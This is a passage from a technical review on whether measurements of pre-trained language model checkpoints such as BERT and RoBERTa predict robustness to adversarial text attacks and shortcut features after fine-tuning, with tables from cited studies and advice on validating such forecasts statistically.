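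Their other explanation is that filling in a blank resembles the pre-training task. To test this, they repeated the comparison with a RoBERTa that had never been pre-trained. The prompt then had no advantage (11.7% against 14.8% for the usual head on BoolQ), so the benefit depends on pre-training. But this result would also follow from the first explanation, because a model without pre-training has no learned features for a random head to distort.

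The rows with one and four templates suggest that averaging predictions is a third cause. On BoolQ, single templates scored between 35.9% and 38.5%, no better than the usual head without its random layer, and even a nonsense phrase, "Ruby emerald" followed by the blank, scored 36.8%. Averaging the predictions of four templates added the remaining 4 to 7 points, since an attacker then has to change the average prediction. Raman and colleagues are right that a single template beats the *usual* head, but for BoolQ under this attack, removing the random layer and averaging several predictions would account for most of the gain they found. On AG News, one template did beat the head without the random layer by about 2 points, though that is close to the variation between seeds.

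### Holding the adaptation fixed

These results can mislead anyone who wants to compare checkpoints. With prompts, BERT kept 31.1% accuracy under TextFooler on BoolQ, more than RoBERTa's 28.2% with the usual head. Comparing those two numbers would make BERT look like the more robust model, although RoBERTa did better under either method. With other attacks, even a comparison within one method isn't straightforward:

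| BoolQ accuracy | BERT, usual head | RoBERTa, usual head | BERT, prompts | RoBERTa, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.1% | 80.6% | 71.4% | 82.0% |
| TextFooler | 21.8% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 42.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 55.7% | 48.1% | 60.1% | 61.5% |
| Misspellings | 55.1% | 42.9% | 60.1% | 51.6% |

Under BERT-Attack, BERT leads RoBERTa by 7.6 points with the usual heads, but the two are about level with prompts. One reason may be that BERT's usual head is a single layer, while RoBERTa's includes the large random layer that Raman and colleagues found to be harmful. BERT leads on misspellings with both methods, so that lead is better evidence of a difference that comes from the checkpoint. It still needs a check for default answers, because always answering "yes" gets about 62% on BoolQ and BERT's clean accuracy is only 9 points higher.

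A test that is informative about pre-training varies the checkpoint and keeps the rest constant:

1. Choose checkpoints that differ in as few respects as possible.
2. Fix the training data, head, stopping rule and attack, including its limits and search size.
3. Give every checkpoint the same budget for choosing a learning rate. A single shared rate can favour one of them.
4. Fine-tune each checkpoint with at least five seeds, and count the runs that fail.
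5. Attack all the resulting models on the same texts, and average the results within each run.
6. Compare the difference between checkpoints with the variation between runs. Ten thousand test texts don't make up for having one run.
7. Repeat the comparison with a second way of adapting the model. In the image tests of Nern and colleagues, for instance, training only a linear head and training the whole model gave very different robustness.

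The comparison of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 by Neerudu and colleagues doesn't meet these conditions. They downloaded fine-tuned BERT models and fine-tuned the other two themselves, so their finding that GPT-2 was the most robust could reflect differences in fine-tuning. The largest gap was on MRPC, where the task is to recognize paraphrases. Random character changes left GPT-2 with 97% of its clean accuracy and BERT with 43%, or about 70% and 36% in absolute terms. Roughly two thirds of the test pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labels every damaged pair a paraphrase gets about 67% right, and one that never does gets 33%. GPT-2 may therefore have labeled nearly all the damaged pairs as paraphrases, and BERT almost none, regardless of the text.

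Tu and colleagues come much closer to the design. They fine-tuned five models in nearly the same way, with five seeds each, and included a BERT with random rather than pre-trained weights. Besides HANS, they used PAWS to test models trained to recognize duplicate questions. PAWS contains pairs of questions with the same words but different meanings. The standard deviations over seeds are in brackets.

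| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random weights | 67.9% (0.5) | 49.9% (0.2) | 40.6% (1.9) |
| BERT base | 84.5% (0.1) | 62.5% (3.4) | 36.1% (0.8) |
| BERT large | 86.2% (0.2) | 71.4% (0.6) | 40.1% (1.8) |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% (0.2) | 74.1% (0.9) | 42.6% (1.9) |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% (0.1) | 77.1% (1.6) | 39.5% (4.8) |

The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture, but RoBERTa was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. RoBERTa scores 11.6 points higher on HANS, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 16 if the seed is the unit of analysis. This is solid evidence that something in RoBERTa's pre-training helps on HANS, at least with this data and fine-tuning method. It doesn't show that the amount of text is responsible, because the two models also differ in their tokenizers and training procedures.

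The benefit does not extend to PAWS, where the BERT with random weights did better than the pre-trained one of the same size. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the examples. When they trained models directly on each challenge set, every model soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. The duplicate-question data contains only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, which may be too few for models to learn such a hard pattern. The conclusion that pre-training makes models robust to misleading word overlap is therefore too broad, even though the test was well controlled.

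Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, went further and changed the pre-training itself. Their method, ALUM, adds a second term to the usual pre-training loss $l(f(x), y)$:

$$l(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\delta}\, l(f(x+\delta), f(x))$$

Here $x$ stands for the token embeddings of a text, $y$ for the hidden words and $\delta$ for a small shift of the embeddings. The new term penalizes the model when such a shift changes its predictions. Liu and colleagues used it for the second half of BERT's million training steps, then fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way. They also trained a control for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took about as much time because adversarial steps are slower. ANLI consists of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, and adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to the passages that its questions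 are about.

| Pre-training of BERT | MNLI accuracy | ANLI accuracy | Adversarial SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million ordinary steps | 84.5% | 47.4% | 54.0 |
| 1.6 million ordinary steps | 85.0% | 47.8% | 56.2 |
| 1 million steps, second half adversarial | 85.8% | 50.1% | 60.4 |

The control shows that 2.2 of the 6.4 points gained on adversarial SQuAD came from training longer rather than from adversarial training. On ANLI, the lead over the control is 2.3 points, but with about 3,200 test pairs the sampling error alone is around 2.4 points, treating the two results as unpaired. Liu and colleagues give no spread over seeds for these BERT results, and each row comes from one pre-training run. Still, chance is unlikely to explain all the gains, because they appear on several tests.

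The adversarially trained model was also better on ordinary text, so some of its gain on the harder tests may come from general competence. Raman and colleagues control for this by measuring effective robustness, which is accuracy under attack among models with equal clean accuracy. They fine-tune each version on different amounts of data, plot accuracy under attack against clean accuracy, and compare the curves. The same procedure would separate robustness from general competence in ALUM. A word-substitution attack on the three BERT models would also be useful, because a model can do well on ANLI and adversarial SQuAD and still fail when an attack searches for synonyms that cause errors.

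## Whether measurements before fine-tuning predict robustness after it

Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. Yet a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because both sentences contain the same words. To explain such errors, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering et al., 2021) proposes that a fine-tuned model's reliance on one feature over another depends on how easily it can extract each one after pre-training, and on how many training examples separate them. If this is right, an assessor could estimate before fine-tuning how strongly a model will rely on a particular shortcut.

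### Two features that compete

Lovering and colleagues distinguish a target feature, which always gives the right label, from a shallow feature, which usually occurs with it. Word overlap is a shallow feature in MNLI, where 90% of the training pairs with overlapping words are cases of entailment. Relying on overlap therefore works well during training but fails on HANS.

One of their own tasks is to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The target feature is whether the subject agrees with the verb, and the shallow feature is whether the noun just before the verb is singular.

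| Features present | Example | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | Yes |
| Shallow only | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. | No |
| Neither | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. | No |

If every training sentence has both features or neither, the two features predict the labels equally well. The shallow feature predicts the wrong label only in sentences where it appears alone. If 20 of 2,000 training sentences are such counterexamples, the counterexample rate is 1%.

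The measure of extractability is description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels:

$$\text{relative extractability of the target} = \frac{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{shallow})}{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{target})}$$

If the shallow feature takes 100 bits and the target feature takes 400, the ratio is 0.25, and the model should need many counterexamples. A ratio above 1 means the target feature is the easier one.

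Lovering and colleagues first trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten numbers, where the shallow feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors on counterexamples, sequences with only the shallow feature, once they made up 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept failing even with a large share of counterexamples. The second ratio is imprecise because the classifiers overfitted the small early portions of data, which raised the target's description length to about 398,000 bits for 200,000 labels, twice what guessing would need.

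One experiment on language models used 20 pairs of features from three areas of English grammar. It started with 2,000 training sentences, added counterexamples at rates of up to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect. The rank correlation between this rate and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Models therefore tended to need fewer counterexamples when the target feature was easy to extract relative to the other feature in its pair.

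With 20 pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.93 to −0.59 for BERT and −0.77 to −0.07 for GPT-2. These intervals are probably too narrow because many pairs share the same grammar. The strength of the correlation also depends on the outcome used. An online summary of *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* uses the average F-score, a measure of classification quality, and reports correlations of 0.79 for BERT and 0.73 for GPT-2, so the gap between the two models nearly disappears.

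### What the extractability result leaves open

Lovering and colleagues measured description lengths by training the whole model to detect each feature, rather than training probes on a frozen model. For the target feature, the model learned to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shallow one, which is the same distinction it later had to learn in fine-tuning. The measurement therefore resembles a small fine-tuning trial, and a linear probe trained on frozen vectors may not predict robustness as well.

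Most of the ratio's predictive power also seems to come from the shallow feature. For RoBERTa, the shallow feature's description length alone had a correlation of −0.73 with the required rate, almost the same as the ratio's −0.74, while the target feature's description length alone had a correlation of only 0.14. This is probably because the shallow features varied much more in difficulty than the target features in every model tested. The results are good evidence that easy shortcuts are hard to unlearn, but weaker evidence that a more extractable target feature protects a model.

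Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown that extractability causes a fine-tuned model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing sentences, to make a feature more extractable, and then checking whether the fine-tuned model uses it more. If extractability is only a sign of something else, such as how often the feature mattered in pre-training, raising it this way might have no effect.

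The correlations also compare pairs of features within one model, but choosing a checkpoint requires comparing models. T5 needed more counterexamples than the other pre-trained models, but Lovering and colleagues suspect this was because they gave it a new linear head instead of letting it answer in words, as it did in pre-training. The difference may therefore come from how T5 was adapted rather than from the checkpoint.

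### Representing a feature and preferring it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared 13 RoBERTa models. They pre-trained 12 themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The other was the published RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion words. Each of their 20 tasks paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, all training sentences with the first label had a main verb ending in *-ing* and also had *the* before *a*. Each test sentence had only one of the two features.

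Warstadt and colleagues first fine-tuned each model to detect each feature separately. Most models were nearly perfect, but those trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the linguistic features. When a linguistic feature and a surface feature both fitted the training data, only RoBERTa-base regularly chose the linguistic one, and even it often chose the surface one. They then replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples.

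| Words of pre-training text | Counterexamples at which the linguistic feature began to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed results with none |

A model can therefore represent a feature long before it prefers that feature, and a probe with accuracy already near 100% cannot show how far the preference has developed. Preferences also varied by surface feature. The models seldom relied on sentence length but strongly preferred capitalization, so a result for one shortcut is weak evidence about another.

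The amount of text may not explain the whole difference between the last two rows. There was only one RoBERTa-base model, and its training text also included news and web pages that the other models' text lacked. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure description lengths. Measuring them for both features in all 13 models would test whether the growing preference follows relative extractability.

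Later results for question answering are less regular. *Think Twice* (2023) found that reliance on shortcuts after fine-tuning mostly fell with more pre-training data and more weights, but RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-base were exceptions for a shortcut based on answer length. The study also included Flan-T5 and T0, which are T5 models trained further on many tasks written as instructions. Flan-T5 relied on shortcuts almost as little as people do on average, while T0 relied on them more than models fine-tuned on a biased dataset. Since both started from T5 models, a score for that family could not have predicted both results.

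### Other kinds of adaptation

Many developers also fine-tune with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text and a reward replaces the correct label. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether extractability also matters in this setting. They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews and rewarded positive continuations when a target feature was present and negative ones when it was absent. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the review, and the shallow feature was the word "review" before the rating.

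Without counterexamples in training, the reward on prompts that separated the target feature from the shallow one was higher when the target feature was relatively easy to extract. This agrees with the results for ordinary fine-tuning. On three tasks of increasing difficulty, GPT-2 needed counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and 50% to earn a high reward on prompts with only the shallow feature.

The 50% figure may not mean that GPT-2 learned the target. In that task, its reward on prompts with both features fell sharply at high rates, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text every time. Such a model would earn full reward on prompts with the shallow feature alone and on prompts with neither feature, because the correct response to both is negative text. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature, but this would not have removed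 the model. Prompts with the target alone would have exposed the problem, but the results on them were mixed.

Extractability is also not straightforward to extend to few-shot prompting, according to *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). There is a parallel in image models, however. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that earlier work found that when two features predicted the label equally well, models typically favoured the one that a linear classifier could read more easily before training.

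### Predicting ordinary performance

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) used probe results to predict accuracy on GLUE, a collection of ordinary language tasks. It tested 25 models with seven kinds of probe, such as one for the tense of the main verb, at each of 12 layers, which gave 84 results for each model. Depending on the task, linear regressions on three of these results had errors 42 to 81% smaller than regressions on random numbers.

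This predicts clean accuracy, and models with nearly equal clean accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. Even for clean accuracy, the figures are probably too optimistic, because the program tried all 95,284 combinations of three results and kept the best one for each task. With only 25 models, some combinations will fit well by chance. A fair baseline would search through the same number of combinations of random numbers.

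The models were not independent, because 20 of them were copies that the researchers had deliberately damaged by training on scrambled text. Copies of one model could appear in both the training and test sets of a regression. The best combination of probes also differed from task to task, so the study does not provide a set of probes for an untested task.

### When the probe and the behaviour disagree

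A natural assumption is that a model becomes more robust to a shortcut as the shortcut becomes harder to find in its representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found mostly the opposite. Debiasing methods train a weak model to solve the task by shortcuts, then use its predictions to direct the main model towards the other examples. One method multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

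$$(1-p_b)^{\gamma}$$

where $p_b$ is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, and one to which it gives only 20% has a weight of 0.64.

Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes to detect two shortcuts in BERT's sentence-pair vectors: whether the first sentence contains all the words of the second (overlap), and whether the second sentence is a contiguous part of the first (subsequence). They report compression, which is the number of bits needed to encode the labels by guessing, divided by the labels' description length. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to extract. The HANS columns give accuracy on pairs where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

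| BERT | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | | 1.4 | |
| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | | 1.9 | |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuned with one debiasing method | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

All eight debiased models did better on HANS than the ordinary one, and the probes extracted both shortcuts more easily from them. Increasing $\gamma$ also made the shortcuts more extractable. Two of the debiasing methods were exceptions when models were trained on SNLI, a similar dataset, where they improved HANS scores but lowered compression.

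Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated the gain in robustness with extractability across debiased models, for seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.76, but each uses only six to eight models, and all seven 95% intervals include zero. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is therefore more convincing than the claim that extractability and the gain in robustness rise together.

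These probes ran on fine-tuned models, so the result does not refute a prediction made from the base model. Mendelson and Belinkov also measured extractability only for the shortcut. The features needed for the right answer may have become more extractable too, which could have raised their extractability relative to the shortcut's. But the result does show that robustness does not require the shortcut to become less extractable.

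Some shortcuts should stay extractable. For example, a model needs to notice the word *not* to understand a sentence, even if it should not treat the word as proof of a contradiction. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features like this, which matter in combination with others, from features that are irrelevant to the label. In its experiments on synthetic data, irrelevant features became harder to extract as their correlation with the label weakened, while features that mattered stayed easy to extract regardless of the correlation. An assessor should therefore decide which kind a shortcut is before interpreting its probe score.

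A model can score better on a challenge set and still rely on shortcuts. *Think Twice* found that models trained directly on a second dataset still relied on shortcuts more than people do, so their better results on that dataset could come partly from shortcuts that happened to work there.

### Robustness can rise and fall during fine-tuning

A forecast of robustness also depends on when the developer stops fine-tuning. The clearest evidence comes from image models. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues repeatedly tested a vision transformer while fine-tuning it on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. With several fine-tuning methods, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. Accuracy on unattacked images reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. The same pre-trained checkpoint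 could therefore produce a model about two and a half times as robust if fine-tuning stopped near step 400 instead of running to the end.

Accuracy levelled off instead of falling far when models were tested on a different kind of image from those they were trained on, such as drawings after training on photographs. Full fine-tuning also did better on this test than training only a linear head (73% against 61%). A forecast of robustness to adversarial attacks may therefore be wrong for other changes to the input.

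To separate robustness from general competence, as Raman and colleagues later did for text, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, used effective robustness:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy on the shifted test} - \beta(\text{accuracy on the ordinary test})$$

Here $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that a line fitted to many other models predicts. If models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually get 65% on the shifted test, one that gets 69% has an effective robustness of 4 points. (They fit the line after converting accuracies to log odds, because the relation is straighter on that scale.)

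In their image models, effective robustness rose and then declined during fine-tuning, even while accuracy on both the original and shifted tests was still rising. By the end, it had vanished on two shifted tests that closely resembled the originals, but some remained on two others. Models without pre-training never had significant effective robustness. Pre-training had therefore given the models an advantage that testing only at the end of fine-tuning could miss completely.

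### What the fine-tuning data can override

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, also studied image models and asked which failures pre-training can prevent. They began with logistic regression, for which they proved that training from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W^{\perp}_{\text{ref}}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

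The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the initial weights along directions in which the training inputs do not vary.

For example, suppose each input has two numbers and the second is zero in all the training data. Two models start with weights of (5, 2) and (0, −1), and the best first weight for the data is 3. Training changes these weights to (3, 2) and (3, −1). The models now give identical answers when the second number is zero, but they can disagree on all other inputs because training never changed the second weight.

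Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in large image models. Pre-training helped when the test images contained something new, such as an unfamiliar tint, but barely helped when errors came from a misleading correlation in the fine-tuning data. They also fine-tuned a hair-colour classifier on 64 examples chosen to remove such a correlation, and it was more robust than one trained on an entire large dataset.

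This suggests that measurements on a base model are more likely to predict failures on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, such as typos in a task whose training text is clean. The language results fit this when the training data has no counterexamples, because a sentence with only the shallow feature is then a new kind of input, and pre-training can influence how the model handles it. If the theorem for logistic regression applied to language models, the fine-tuning data alone would determine how they handle such sentences once it included counterexamples. In practice, the language models needed varying numbers of counterexamples, so pre-training still had an influence. An assessor who can see the fine-tuning data should count the counterexamples to each suspected shortcut as well as measure the shortcut's extractability.

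### How to validate a score

A score that ranks checkpoints before fine-tuning needs a test of whether the ranking holds afterwards. The adversarial sensitivity score, for example, did not predict the robustness of fully fine-tuned image models, and sensitivity to weight noise concerns lost abilities rather than resistance to perturbed text. A validation study could run as follows:

1. Choose one score and one outcome, such as the normalized shift under typos and accuracy under the same typos after fine-tuning.
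2. Choose the layer, edit strength and other settings on a few development tasks, then leave them unchanged.
3. Collect checkpoints from many model families, and compute the score for each before any fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tune every checkpoint on new tasks with one fixed recipe and at least five seeds, as in any fair comparison of checkpoints, and average the results.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the score and the outcome on the new tasks, controlling for clean accuracy and model size.
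6. Compare the score's forecasts with those from simpler measurements that are also available beforehand, such as model size and clean NLL.

Averaging over seeds matters because seed noise weakens the measured correlation. Suppose checkpoints differ in true HANS accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 points, and seeds add noise with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, as in one of the BERT results. A true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.58 with one run per checkpoint and about 0.67 with five.

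Controlling for clean accuracy can change the conclusion. If $x$ is the score, $y$ the robustness and $z$ the clean accuracy, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the score correlates with robustness at 0.7, and clean accuracy correlates with both at 0.8. The partial correlation is $(0.7 - 0.64)/0.36 = 0.17$, so the score adds very little information about robustness beyond clean accuracy. For a rank correlation, the assessor first converts all three quantities to ranks. Effective robustness is an alternative control if there are enough other models to fit the line that predicts robustness from clean accuracy.

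### How many checkpoints are enough

The usual approximate interval for a correlation $r$ over $n$ checkpoints comes from Fisher's transformation:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For $r = 0.7$ and $n = 8$, $\operatorname{artanh}(0.7)$ is 0.867 and the margin is $1.96/\sqrt{5} = 0.877$. The limits are therefore −0.009 and 1.744, which convert back to an interval of −0.01 to 0.94. Because this interval includes zero, a correlation of 0.7 in a sample of this size is compatible with no relation.

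| Checkpoints | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

Rank correlations have slightly wider intervals. Each control variable reduces the effective number of checkpoints by one, so with two controls the expression under the root becomes $n-5$. A partial correlation of 0.7 over eight checkpoints then has an interval of −0.26 to 0.96. Without controls, a study needs about 29 checkpoints for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

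More seeds and more test texts make each checkpoint's result more precise but don't increase $n$. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run add little to $n$ because their weights are so similar. A study with 30 checkpoints from each of three runs has 90 rows of data but may support a conclusion only about those three runs. The assessor should therefore resample whole model families when computing the interval, and check whether the correlation holds when any one family is left out.

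A study of 30 checkpoints with five seeds each takes 150 fine-tuning runs per task. Someone choosing between three checkpoints can fine-tune each with five seeds in 15 runs and test their robustness directly. Those runs should continue to the stopping point planned for the real application, because the ranking early in fine-tuning may change later.
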